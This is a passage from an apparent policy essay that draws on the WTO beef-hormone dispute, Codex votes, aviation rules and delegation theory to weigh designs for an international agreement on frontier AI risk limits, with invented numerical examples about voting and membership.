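The United States and Canada challenged the ban, and a WTO panel ruled against the EU in 1997. On appeal, the WTO Appellate Body's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998) upheld the main result but replaced much of the reasoning.

The panel had held that national rules must in effect match Codex standards. The Appellate Body disagreed, because that reading would have turned recommendations into binding law without the members' clear consent. It held that a government's right to choose a higher level of protection is a right in itself, not an exception to a general duty to follow Codex. But a government that chooses a stricter level must still base its measure on a risk assessment.

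The test it set was fairly generous, since a risk assessment only has to give the measure reasonable support. The assessment doesn't have to show that the risk reaches a minimum size, and it can come from another government or an international organisation. A government may rely on the views of a minority of qualified scientists if it acts in good faith. It may also consider the risk that farmers will misuse a drug, because people face risks "in the real world where people live and work and die".

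The EU still lost. Its studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer in general, but did not cover the residues left in meat from treated cattle. One expert had estimated the risk at between zero and one in a million, but he had not studied such residues, and the Appellate Body thought his opinion could not outweigh the studies of them. The EU also feared that farmers would give cattle too much of the hormones or inject them wrongly, but it had not assessed how much harm this might do.

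Codex had no standard for a sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate, but the ban on it also failed because the EU had no assessment of it. The United States and Canada had studies of this hormone but declined to submit them, saying they were confidential. Because the ban failed even without a Codex standard, the close vote in Rome mattered less to the legal result than both sides had expected.

The panel had also accused the EU of inconsistency because, despite the ban, it allowed farmers to feed piglets carbadox, an antimicrobial known to cause cancer by damaging genes. The Appellate Body agreed that the difference in treatment was unjustified, but did not find that it resulted in discrimination or disguised protection, so the EU won this point. It also thought it absurd to compare the ban with the EU's failure to regulate hormones that occur naturally in food. A government's risk tolerance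 can thus be inconsistent and still lawful, provided the inconsistency doesn't favour its own producers.

### Sanctions and a second ruling

An arbitrator gave the EU 15 months, until 13 May 1999, to comply, but the EU kept the ban. WTO arbitrators then valued the lost beef trade at $116.8 million a year for the United States and 11.3 million Canadian dollars a year for Canada. That summer, both countries imposed 100 percent duties on European goods, including Roquefort cheese, whose makers had no part in the dispute.

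Meanwhile, the European Commission paid for 17 studies of the hormones. Its scientific committee issued an opinion in 1999 and reviewed it in 2000 and 2002. In 2003, the EU adopted a new directive that kept the permanent ban for oestradiol-17β, the hormone its scientists considered carcinogenic, and made the ban on the other five provisional. The EU argued that it had now complied with the ruling, but the United States and Canada disagreed and kept their duties.

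A panel had again found against the EU, but the WTO Appellate Body reversed those findings in the second appeal, *United States* (2008), better known as *Continued Suspension*. It found that two of the panel's scientific experts had institutional ties that compromised the panel's impartiality. The panel had also required a government using Article 5.7 to have new evidence that overturned the fundamentals of earlier knowledge. The Appellate Body held that the evidence need only cast doubt on whether scientists could still assess the risk objectively.

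A test 100 times more sensitive than older ones found less oestradiol in children before puberty than scientists had previously measured. If children naturally have less of the hormone, the same residue in meat is larger relative to what their bodies produce. One expert doubted that the levels were as low as the first study reported, but accepted that they were lower than scientists had believed. Such a finding is a reason to check the earlier safety assessments, though it doesn't overturn toxicology.

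The Appellate Body also rejected the panel's view that a government's level of protection has no bearing on whether the evidence is sufficient. Simple statistics support the Appellate Body. If a harm occurs in none of 300 independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its probability is below about 1 percent. To be equally confident that it is below 0.01 percent, we need about 30,000 trials. In the invented example, E could be satisfied with evidence that is almost useless to A. Because a cautious government can need more science before it can decide at all, *p* and *t* are less separate than the SPS Agreement suggests.

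After ten years of litigation and research, the Appellate Body still did not decide whether the European ban was lawful. It said it could not complete the analysis because of the panel's errors and the disputed facts. The American and Canadian duties could therefore stay in place, and the Appellate Body recommended that the parties start new proceedings.

### A settlement that left both tolerances alone

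The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2012) describes a memorandum that the United States and the EU signed in May 2009 to phase in changes over several years. The EU opened a duty-free quota for high-quality beef from cattle raised without the hormones, and in May 2011 the United States announced the end of its higher duties.

American officials later grew dissatisfied, and in December 2016 they began a procedure that could have brought the duties back. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Union* (2019) ended that procedure. It reserved for the United States part of the beef quota, which had been open to all eligible suppliers. The American share started at 18,500 of the 45,000 tonnes and rose to 35,000 in the seventh year, which began in January 2026. Other beef exporters had no vote on the settlement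 but bore much of the burden, as their combined share fell from 26,500 tonnes in the first year to 10,000 in the seventh.

While the agreement is in force, the United States may not reimpose the duties and neither side may ask for a new panel on compliance. The two sides must meet to review the agreement by December 2029. Unless they then notify the WTO of an agreed solution, both keep their original legal rights. The US Trade Representative's page on the case, *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*, still lists the dispute as "Pending".

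The settlement works because American ranchers who want to sell to Europe can raise some animals without hormones and certify them, while the rest of the industry carries on as before. This is the second option in the developer's choice described earlier, in which a company makes a separate version for the strict market. Neither government had to change its risk tolerance or admit that its science was wrong.

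### What the duty to justify achieved

The duty to justify departing from the common standard improved the evidence. Without the 1998 ruling, the EU would have had much less reason to commission 17 studies or to ask whether all six hormones deserved the same treatment. By making its ban on five of them provisional, the EU at least admitted that the case against those five was weaker. American officials also got a public account of the EU's reasons, which they could dispute point by point.

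The EU still banned hormone-treated beef in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2017), and the quota remains limited to hormone-free meat. The EU accepted duties on its exports for almost 12 years rather than lift the ban. We can't tell how far the new studies informed its decision and how far it commissioned them to defend a decision it had already made. Requiring a government to justify its decision gives it a motive to commission studies for either purpose, but outsiders can check the studies in both cases.

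The EU held out on genetically modified crops as well as beef. In November 2006, the WTO adopted a panel report on European delays in approving these crops, and the EU was still filing progress reports on the case almost 20 years later, as EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026) shows.

A strict government can also act without anyone's permission. In September 2026 the EU suspended imports of Brazilian meat and other animal products, arguing that Brazil had not given sufficient guarantees about antibiotics used to speed growth. Associated Press' *European Union halts imports of Brazilian goods including beef* reports that Brazil sold the EU about $1 billion of beef in 2025. A Brazilian economist called the suspension "a political measure" to shield European farmers from a new trade deal. He may be right, but Brazil's exporters lose sales while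 the dispute continues.

Governments would struggle to get the evidence they needed to meet a similar duty for frontier AI. A government that barred a foreign model because AI in general can help hackers would be in the EU's position in 1998, needing an assessment of that model, or at least of that use. The model's home jurisdiction might hold the best test results and refuse to share them, as the United States and Canada did with melengestrol acetate. The SPS Agreement lets an exporting country demand a stricter government's reasons, but gives the stricter government no general right to see the exporter's unpublished studies. An AI agreement that copied the duty to justify should include that right.

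The duty is much lighter if members already have a shared evaluator. Suppose the common standard were 0.1 percent and the evaluator estimated a new model's yearly risk at 0.08 percent. A and B could justify refusing the model by citing that estimate and their own lower limits, since the Appellate Body allows a government to use someone else's assessment. But no shared evaluator yet produces such estimates for frontier models.

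### How aviation lets governments fall short

The 193 members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) need common rules because aircraft cross borders every day, but many governments can't meet every rule. Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, lets a government depart from a standard if it finds compliance impracticable or considers a different rule necessary. It must notify ICAO immediately. When ICAO amends a standard, a government that will not change its own rules has 60 days to give notice. ICAO then informs the other members. The government doesn't have to prove that it is right or get anyone's approval.

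Many differences are harmless once they are on record and pilots know to guard against the mistakes they can cause. ICAO's standard unit for air pressure is the hectopascal, but American controllers give altimeter settings in inches of mercury. A pilot who hears "992" and sets 29.92 inches instead of 992 hectopascals will fly roughly 600 feet lower than the altimeter shows.

Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, governments have to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. A country that sets weaker requirements therefore loses its automatic right to have its certificates and licences recognised abroad.

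Under the same article, a country that sets stricter rules for its own airlines can't always keep out foreign crews that meet the international minimum. In November 2006, ICAO raised the age limit for airline pilots from 60 to 65, provided that the other pilot was under 60. The United States kept its limit of 60 for American airlines for another year, but had to admit foreign crews with 64-year-old captains.

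Under Article 12 of the Chicago Convention, governments cannot substitute their own rules of the air for ICAO's over the high seas. No country controls that airspace, and aircraft following different rules there could collide.

Declaring differences is only useful if governments report them honestly, so ICAO also audits governments. Since 1999 its auditors have examined whether each government has the laws, inspectors and procedures to supervise aviation. A government's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. The world average was a little under 70 percent in the early 2020s. ICAO's 2020 safety plan set a target of 95 percent for every country by 2030. Governments tend to score lowest on having enough qualified technical staff.

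The score measures a government's ability to supervise airlines, not the share of standards it meets or the safety of its flights. Auditors also ask whether the government has a procedure for finding and reporting its differences from the standards, and many have no effective procedure. A government that has reported no differences may comply fully or may never have checked.

Publicity gives the audits some force. In 2015 ICAO announced a significant safety concern about Thailand's supervision of its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and the Thai government rebuilt its regulator. ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017. But the sanction worked because Japan and South Korea could turn away aircraft at their borders.

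### Which device suits a hazard that crosses borders

The example of the five invented governments can show how each device affects a danger that crosses borders. As in the earlier calculation, each country has one developer, whose model carries exactly the yearly risk its government allows. Suppose the five governments agree on a common standard of 0.1 percent, which is C's own limit.

| Device (invented example) | A | B | C | D | E | Chance of at least one catastrophe a year |
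|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Free floor | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| Floor with a duty to justify, if A and B fail to justify | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Declared differences, if D and E declare them | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.65 |

All the figures are percentages. The last row shows the same result as having no agreement, except that A, B and C now know officially what D and E allow. If only E declared a difference, the total would be about 1.26 percent, three and a half times the result under the free floor.

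For such a hazard, the free floor is the best of the three. When A is stricter than the standard, the others are slightly safer, so they have little reason to demand that A justify its rule scientifically. When E is laxer, everyone bears the extra risk, and a declaration doesn't reduce it. By contrast, Europeans who don't eat hormone-treated beef aren't exposed to its residues, however much Americans eat, so the EU could protect its own consumers at the border. A can't protect itself by refusing E's model if people elsewhere can use the model to attack A's hospitals.

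The other two devices are still useful in an AI agreement. A duty to justify makes sense when A bars a foreign model that meets the common standard, because the ban costs the developer sales and A might be protecting its own company. Declared differences make sense for rules that affect only the country setting them, such as how a chatbot must label its answers. Negotiators could also let governments that lack the staff to comply fall short of the standard temporarily. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits, and the SPS Agreement allows them time-limited exceptions. Such an exception would be much more dangerous if the government hosted a frontier developer.

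If governments cannot opt out of the floor, however, one that dislikes it may refuse to join. If E stayed outside an agreement set at 0.1 percent and the other four complied, the total risk would be 1.26 percent, the same as if E had joined and declared a difference, but the others would lose the notice and the audits. If all five accepted a weaker floor of 0.5 percent, D would not have to change its limit, E would only have to halve its own, and the total risk would be the 1.16 percent calculated earlier. A would therefore be slightly safer under the weaker floor with E inside the agreement than under the stricter one with E outside.

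## Choosing the members and the voting rule

Whether a government joins an agreement depends partly on how the members will vote. A permissive government will hesitate to join if stricter members can outvote it, and a cautious one will hesitate if a single permissive member can block every proposal. Negotiators therefore have to settle membership and voting together, usually before anyone knows which models the body will have to judge.

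### The limit that each voting rule produces

The five invented governments, A to E, accept yearly risks of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 percent. Suppose they vote on a common limit by comparing two proposals at a time, and each government likes a limit less the further it is from its own in either direction. C, D and E would choose 0.1 percent over 0.05 percent, and A, B and C would choose it over 0.5 percent. No proposal can beat C's limit, because D and E will always join C against a stricter one, and A and B will always join C against a looser one. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black published the general result that majority voting under these conditions selects the median member's choice.

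E would gain nothing by claiming to tolerate 10 percent, since C would still be in the middle. But majority voting doesn't account for how much each government has at stake. E would have one vote in five even if it hosted every developer.

Unanimity gives E a veto. If failing to agree means having no common limit, and E prefers that to a limit stricter than its own, E can block anything below 1 percent. The other four already have stricter limits, so a common limit of 1 percent would change nothing. To get a lower one, they would have to offer E something it wants, such as access to their markets. If four of the five votes were enough, E could no longer block a limit alone, and D's 0.5 percent would be the strictest that could pass.

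These results depend on what happens if the vote fails. If nobody may release a model until the members agree on a limit, and each government prefers this ban to any limit looser than its own, the cautious governments hold the veto instead.

| Votes needed out of five (invented example) | Strictest limit that can pass if failure means no limit | Loosest limit that can pass if failure means no release |
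|---|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 4 | 0.5 percent | 0.05 percent |
| 5 | 1 percent | 0.01 percent |

The choice of default changes the limit by a factor of 100 under unanimity but makes no difference under a simple majority. Governments occasionally agree on a restrictive default. In 2018 the EU and nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed to keep commercial fishing out of the central Arctic Ocean for at least 16 years while scientists studied the fish stocks. Nobody was fishing there commercially yet, so no industry had to stop. Frontier AI developers already have customers and investors, so their home governments would be much less willing to start from a ban.

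Admitting new members can change the standard as much as changing the voting rule can. If two more governments with E's limit of 1 percent joined the five, D would become the median member and a majority would choose 0.5 percent, five times the earlier limit. Departures can make the standard stricter. If D and E left because they found 0.1 percent too strict, B would become the median of the remaining three and the limit would fall to 0.05 percent. C might then leave as well. Without some protection, a majority-rule body could become stricter and smaller with each departure until its standard covered very few governments.

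### When a strict club is safer than a loose agreement for everyone

Cautious governments may therefore have to choose between a strict club that some governments stay out of and a loose agreement that everyone joins. Suppose, for illustration, that each model carries a yearly risk of 0.1 percent if built under the club's rules, 2 percent if built outside the club, and 1 percent under the loose agreement. If the total number of models is the same either way, the club is safer when its rules cover more than about 53 percent of them.

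Let *s* be the share of models that outsiders build. The average risk with the club, in percent, is 0.1(1 − *s*) + 2*s*, or 0.1 + 1.9*s*. The club is safer than the loose agreement when this is below 1 percent, which happens when *s* is less than 0.9 / 1.9, or about 47 percent. If outsiders build 30 percent of models, the average risk with the club is 0.67 percent, and if they build 60 percent, it is 1.24 percent.

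For other figures, the break-even share is (*u* − *c*) / (*o* − *c*), where *c* is the risk inside the club, *o* the risk outside it and *u* the risk under the universal rule.

| Invented case | Risk inside club | Risk outside | Risk under universal rule | Club is safer if outsiders build less than |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original figures | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 47 percent |
| Club eliminates its own risk | 0 | 2 | 1 | 50 percent |
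| Outsiders are more careful | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1 | 82 percent |
| Outsiders are more reckless | 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 18 percent |
| Universal rule is stricter | 0.1 | 2 | 0.5 | 21 percent |

Making the club perfectly safe raises the break-even point only from 47 to 50 percent. Members would do better to make outsiders more careful, for instance by setting conditions on what outsiders may sell in the club's markets.

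The calculation assumes that the total number of models is the same in both cases, that a catastrophe does equal damage wherever the model was built, and that governments obey whichever rule they adopt. Its most doubtful assumption is that developers stay where they are. Suppose outsiders build 30 percent of models at first, and the club's rules drive some developers abroad. Once about a quarter of the club's models have moved, outsiders build more than 47 percent and the club has lost its advantage.

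How much a club reduces risk depends on the share of models able to cause the harm that its members build, not on how many governments sign. A club without the United States and China would leave out most of the leading developers. If its members built a tenth of the models able to cause the harm, the average risk in the example would be 1.81 percent, nearly as high as with no club.

The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 governments had ratified it and those governments accounted for at least two thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. An AI agreement could set a similar condition based on how much computing power or how many frontier developers the ratifying countries have. Early members would know that they would not be bound alone, but a few large countries could delay the agreement by staying out.

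### Two votes in Rome

The members of the Codex Alimentarius Commission normally decide by consensus but can vote by simple majority. They voted in 2012 on ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The United States and about 26 other countries allowed it, while the EU, China and Taiwan did not accept any residue of it in meat.

JECFA, the committee of scientists that advises Codex, assessed the drug in 2004, 2006 and 2010. It set an acceptable daily intake of 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight, based on a study of six healthy men. In 2009 the EU's food safety agency judged that study too weak to support any acceptable intake. JECFA looked at the evidence again and kept its figure.

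The draft limits reached the last of the eight steps in the Codex procedure, but members could not agree to adopt them. In 2011 they voted on whether to hold a vote on adoption. *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance* (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012) reports that 59 members were in favour, 68 were against and nine abstained, so the limits stayed at the eighth step.

The Commission returned to the subject in Rome in July 2012. No delegation had changed its position much, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). Ghana asked for a vote on adoption. The EU asked for a secret ballot, though its observer had complained about one in the 1995 vote on beef hormones. Members agreed to the secret ballot by 92 votes to 41, agreed to proceed to a vote by 68 to 64, and adopted the limits by 69 to 67, so one switched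 vote in the majority would have produced a tie. Seven members abstained, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*.

The limits for ractopamine are 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney. A 60-kilogram adult who ate 300 grams of muscle, 100 grams of liver and 50 grams of kidney at those limits would take in 11.5 micrograms of the drug, about a fifth of JECFA's acceptable daily intake. According to UN News' *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary drug*, Codex sets residue levels and leaves the approval of drugs to governments, so the vote did not authorise any farmer to use ractopamine.

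The EU and eight other countries recorded reservations. USDA described the opposition as mainly about consumer concerns and considered the science settled, apart from a limit for lung tissue. This account suited the American position and left out the doubts about the six men. The two sides differed over both *p* and *t*, and a vote could not resolve either difference.

The vote had legal consequences despite the narrow majority, because WTO judges treat Codex standards as the benchmark for national food rules. Alemanno and Capodieci expected the vote to help exporters challenge countries that banned residues, and doubted that a standard adopted so narrowly should carry the same weight as one adopted by consensus. Legally it probably does, because in a 2002 case about sardine labelling the WTO Appellate Body accepted that an international standard counts even if it was not adopted by consensus.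 That case concerned a different trade agreement, but Alemanno and Capodieci thought the reasoning could apply to food safety too.

### What importers did after the vote

No government challenged a ractopamine ban before a WTO panel in the decade after the vote, and the largest importers mostly ignored the new limits. The EU and China kept their bans. Russia joined the WTO a month after the Rome meeting, then began demanding proof that meat was free of the drug, and blocked imports of American beef and pork in February 2013.

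Taiwan changed its rules slowly. Its government published draft limits for beef in August 2012, which took effect the next month, but it kept its ban on residues in pork until January 2021. The United States had been pressing Taiwan over beef for years, so the Codex vote may have given the government a respectable reason for a change it already meant to make.

In October 2019 Tyson and the American arm of JBS, two of the largest pork companies in the United States, announced that they would stop taking pigs raised with ractopamine so that they could sell more pork to China. China's ban, which was stricter than the international standard, thus changed farming in the United States, where the drug was legal. The majority in Rome could set the Codex standard but could not make a large importer buy the meat.

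Seeking consensus has drawbacks too, including long delays. Limits for a hormone that raises milk production in cows had waited at the final step since 1995, and in 2012 Codex sent them back for another scientific review. At the same meeting, the EU and others opposed asking JECFA to assess zilpaterol, a drug similar to ractopamine, because the EU would block consensus on the result anyway. The United States objected that members should not prejudge a drug before scientists had assessed it, and Codex put zilpaterol on the list for assessment. It adopted limits for that drug in 2023, again by a vote. A government that can block a standard has a reason to block the research too, which is a good argument for letting scientists start an assessment without every member's consent.

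Most Codex decisions never come to a vote. The 2012 session also adopted more than 270 limits for pesticide residues. Even after winning, the American delegation said that voting should be a rare exception. That seems sensible for a body that cannot enforce its standards. A vote may be the only way out of a long deadlock, but the losing side will often keep its own rules.

### Starting small or starting with everyone

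The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that the order in which governments join affects how much they agree to. If every government takes part from the beginning, the reluctant ones weaken the first agreement. If the governments most willing to cooperate start alone and admit others gradually, newcomers have to accept the existing rules. An agreement built this way can gain many members and still require more of them than one that had many members from the start.

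Suppose three of the invented governments, A, B and C, begin alone and choose B's limit, 0.05 percent, by majority vote. D and E join later and accept it. Under the founders' rules, any change needs four votes out of five, so C, D and E cannot loosen the limit even though all three would like to. If all five had started together under majority voting, they would have chosen 0.1 percent. Starting with three members halves the limit, but only if the founders protect it against later majorities and D and E still want to join.

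A small group of countries can draw others into a common standard, as happened in banking. In January 1987 the American and British authorities agreed on a common measure of bank capital. Japanese and continental European banks needed access to New York and London, and their governments feared that the two countries would apply the new measure to foreign banks. The Basel Committee, which then had 12 member countries, adopted its own accord in July 1988. More than 100 countries later adopted some version of it, although most had no seat on the committee. The United States and Britain could start this process because they controlled markets that everyone else needed. A group of cautious governments without large AI developers would have to get the same leverage from the customers in its own markets.

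Outsiders may also form a rival group instead of joining. The 29 countries founding the World AI Cooperation Organization could become members of a second system with its own tests. A small club would then have to negotiate with that system's members as well as with individual latecomers, and developers could choose between two standards.

Michael Gilligan replied in 2004 that the trade-off between depth and breadth comes from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom had assumed this, as had most others who wrote about the problem. If members can commit to different levels, a reluctant government can join with a modest commitment and the others need not weaken theirs. Trade agreements work this way, since each WTO member has its own schedule of maximum tariffs.

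A floor that members may exceed already applies part of Gilligan's idea, because A and B can stay strict after E joins. But the floor has to be loose enough for E, and a loose floor requires no change from governments that already meet it. In the earlier example with one developer in each country, a floor of 0.5 percent left a 1.16 percent chance of at least one catastrophe a year, and D did not have to change its limit. Suppose instead that the five negotiate a separate promise from each government. E again accepts 0.5 percent, D accepts 0.25 percent, and A, B and C keep their limits. The yearly chance of at least one catastrophe falls to about 0.91 percent, and all five governments remain members.

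Separate promises are harder to negotiate and compare, and each government has a motive to offer as little as it can. Under the 2015 Paris climate agreement, nearly every country makes its own pledge, and together the pledges have fallen well short of the agreement's temperature goals. Frontier AI developers can also move, so if D and E promise different limits, a developer that finds D's too strict can build in E. Gilligan's reply is strongest for duties such as reporting incidents or paying for tests, where one member's modest contribution does not attract the activity the others are trying to control.

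### Three possible memberships for AI standards

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compares three groups that could write AI standards through government testing institutes. The first column of the table below lists each group's members. Responsiveness means how quickly the group could write and revise a standard, and legitimacy means how far other countries and affected people would accept it.

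| Members | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration (ten countries and the EU) | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Members of the global standards bodies ISO and IEC | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work inside |

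The Seoul signatories are wealthy and mostly allied with the United States. Fort expects them to agree on thresholds more easily than a wider group would, because they have similar values and appetite for risk. He thinks others might copy the result, but China might reject rules it did not help write. The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC had 39 participating members in 2024, including Brazil, India and Rwanda. It normally revises standards every five years, which is far too slow for a test of frontier models, and its members are general standards organisations that mostly lack deep expertise in AI.

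The ratings are Fort's judgements, and two years of events support only some of them. Fort expected that Washington and Beijing could most usefully work on incidents, which looks right, since in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for reporting them. The Seoul signatories have not agreed on a threshold. Their governments turned out to be less alike than Fort supposed, and the United States now opposes the kind of common rule the group was meant to write.

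Fort recommends using all three memberships at once for different tasks, which fits the coverage calculation reasonably well. A small group can develop a test for everyone, but a limit on dangerous models needs the governments that host the developers to take part, even if that makes the negotiation slow or awkward.

### Who signed what in 2026

In September 2026 Norway and Finland led a call for tighter control of frontier AI. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries signed it, as did the European Commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore. The signatories wanted mandatory testing before release, with enough access for outside experts to judge the risks. They also wanted governments to coordinate standards and consider a new international body. The United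 States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

France gathered governments and companies for a separate declaration, the Paris Call, on 9 November. Reports differ on how many signed because the organisers kept adding names. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. It also lists ten companies and four civil society groups, and notes that the call remains open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government posted the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, for a total of nine. It lists nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI without explanation.

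The wording changed slightly too. The Canadian copy calls for quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), on the French president's website, add verification. Anyone who cites the call should therefore say which copy they used.

The signatories of the Paris Call promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promised to keep the ability to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. But they agreed to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so each government keeps its own threshold. This probably made it easier for Japan to sign. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to overseeing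 models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

The Paris Call contains no shared risk limits, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, and the French safety group CeSIA said it was weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, joined the discussion.

The United States and China announced their own dialogue in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it would meet by November. The two governments could not settle on a name, so the White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and China's State Council calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Otherwise the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical.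 Under both, the two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for incidents.

| Grouping | Governments | Companies | Main commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian and Finnish call, September | 21 countries and the European Commission | None | Call for mandatory testing before release, common standards and possibly a new international body |
| Paris Call, November | 9 on the Dutch list | 9 on the Dutch list | Common evaluation framework, shared results, incident reporting, shutdown mechanisms |
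| US-China dialogue, September | 2 | None | Exchange of views and a channel for incidents |

The Paris Call was milder than the September call but attracted fewer governments, the opposite of what a simple trade-off between depth and breadth would predict. Norway, Finland, Canada and the Netherlands signed both, and Britain, France and Japan signed only the Paris Call, but Germany, Spain, Australia and Singapore were not on the Dutch list of 10 November. Some of them may not have been asked in time, and more could still join. Unlike the September call, the Paris Call was also signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Their promises cover some of the most capable American models even though the American government has promised nothing. The governments that signed have little power to make an American company keep its promises, except through the conditions they set for selling in their own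 markets.

The US-China dialogue has the opposite strengths. Its two members host most of the developers that matter, so even a modest common rule could cover more of the dangerous models than a strict rule among all the other signatories. So far they have agreed on very little. Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said the talks would also aim to prevent misunderstandings and keep human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The agreement also concerns military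 use of AI, so it would not stop a developer in either country from releasing a dangerous model.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to bring the two groups together by brokering a global AI agreement when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20's members include the United States, China, India and Japan, which stayed out of the September call, and Germany, Canada and Australia, which signed it. The G20 also works by consensus, so the United States and China would each be in E's position under unanimity when negotiating a common limit for frontier models.

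## How much authority to delegate, and how to keep control of it

Governments can vote on a common limit once a year, but developers release new models every few weeks. Governments usually have permanent staff run the tests, notice when a result crosses the limit and tell the members. Delegation means giving an international body authority to act on its members' behalf. It differs from pooling, in which members decide jointly by a vote that no single member can veto, so a government may be outvoted. The risk in delegating is that the staff may have aims of their own or do the work badly.

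### What governments gain and risk

Economists and political scientists call the party that hands over a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, in *Delegation under anarchy* (2006), apply principal-agent theory to international organisations. They define delegation as a conditional grant of authority, limited in time or scope, that the principals can revoke.

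Delegation gives governments expertise, since few ministries could test a frontier model themselves. It also makes bargaining easier, because one secretariat can collect every member's position and draft a compromise. Finally, it makes a government's commitments more credible. A government that suspects it will give in to its own developers next year can guard against this by giving the judgement to people who don't depend on those developers. Many governments let central banks set interest rates for a similar reason.

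The main risk is what Hawkins and colleagues call agency slack, which is independent action by the agent that the principals don't want. An AI evaluator that kept running old tests because they were easy would be shirking. If its staff thought frontier models should not exist and always chose the most pessimistic assumptions, that would be slippage, because they would be moving policy towards their own preferences. Supervising the agent also costs money, even when it is loyal.

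Hawkins and colleagues also distinguish discretion, the leeway that principals deliberately grant, from autonomy, the room for independent action that remains after all their controls. United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for particular results. An AI evaluator could be in the same position if it chose its own tests but depended on one government for access to the models.

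### How governments keep control

The simplest way for governments to keep control is to give an international body's staff a narrow mandate. The International Maritime Organization has a staff of about 300, who mainly support committees of government delegates and help draft the budget (Hooghe and Marks, 2014, *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*). Governments adopt the shipping rules themselves, by majority vote.

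A narrow mandate may expand over time. In *Discovering cooperation* (2023), Lenz, Ceka and colleagues studied 41 regional organisations between 1950 and 2019 and found that when the founding agreement was open-ended, members gradually took on new problems together, which created demand for more delegation. A government that wants an AI body to do only testing should therefore insist on a closed list of tasks.

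Governments can also keep control through funding and the threat of leaving. When the United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the World Health Organization, WHO lost its largest donor and cut its planned two-year budget by about a fifth.

Appointments can be an even stronger control. World Trade Organization members choose the judges of its Appellate Body by consensus, so any one government can block an appointment. The United States began doing so in 2017, and since December 2019 the court, which had ruled on European beef, has had too few judges to hear an appeal. Governments can also require periodic review, for instance by having a body's authority expire after five years unless members renew it. If renewal requires consensus, any one member can end that authority by blocking renewal.

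All of these controls weaken the commitment that made delegation attractive. If the leading developer's home government can cut an evaluator's budget or block its director, the evaluator has a reason to report low risks. A cautious government would want long, fixed terms for senior staff and a budget set by formula. It would probably accept a rule that lets a large group of members, but no single member, discipline the body.

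### Why uncertainty makes delegation costly

Hawkins and colleagues expect governments to delegate less as their preferences diverge. *International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation* (Awad and Riquelme, 2024) adds a reason based on information, and concludes that states delegate only if they are sufficiently aligned and fairly certain of each other's preferences.

Their model has two states and an international organisation. Each state knows its own ideal policy exactly, but knows only the range in which the other's lies. Each wants its policy to be close to both its own ideal and the other state's policy. The states first send signals about what they want, which can include conspicuous spending. Then either each state sets its own policy, or the organisation sets both, giving the states' interests equal weight. The organisation has no expertise and learns about the states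 only from their signals.

Awad and Riquelme (2022), in *International Coordination and the Informational Rationale for Delegation*, an earlier draft, give France as an example of conspicuous spending. France promoted its colour television standard abroad through exhibitions, subsidies and help with market research, and some of that money may have served to show other governments how strongly it felt.

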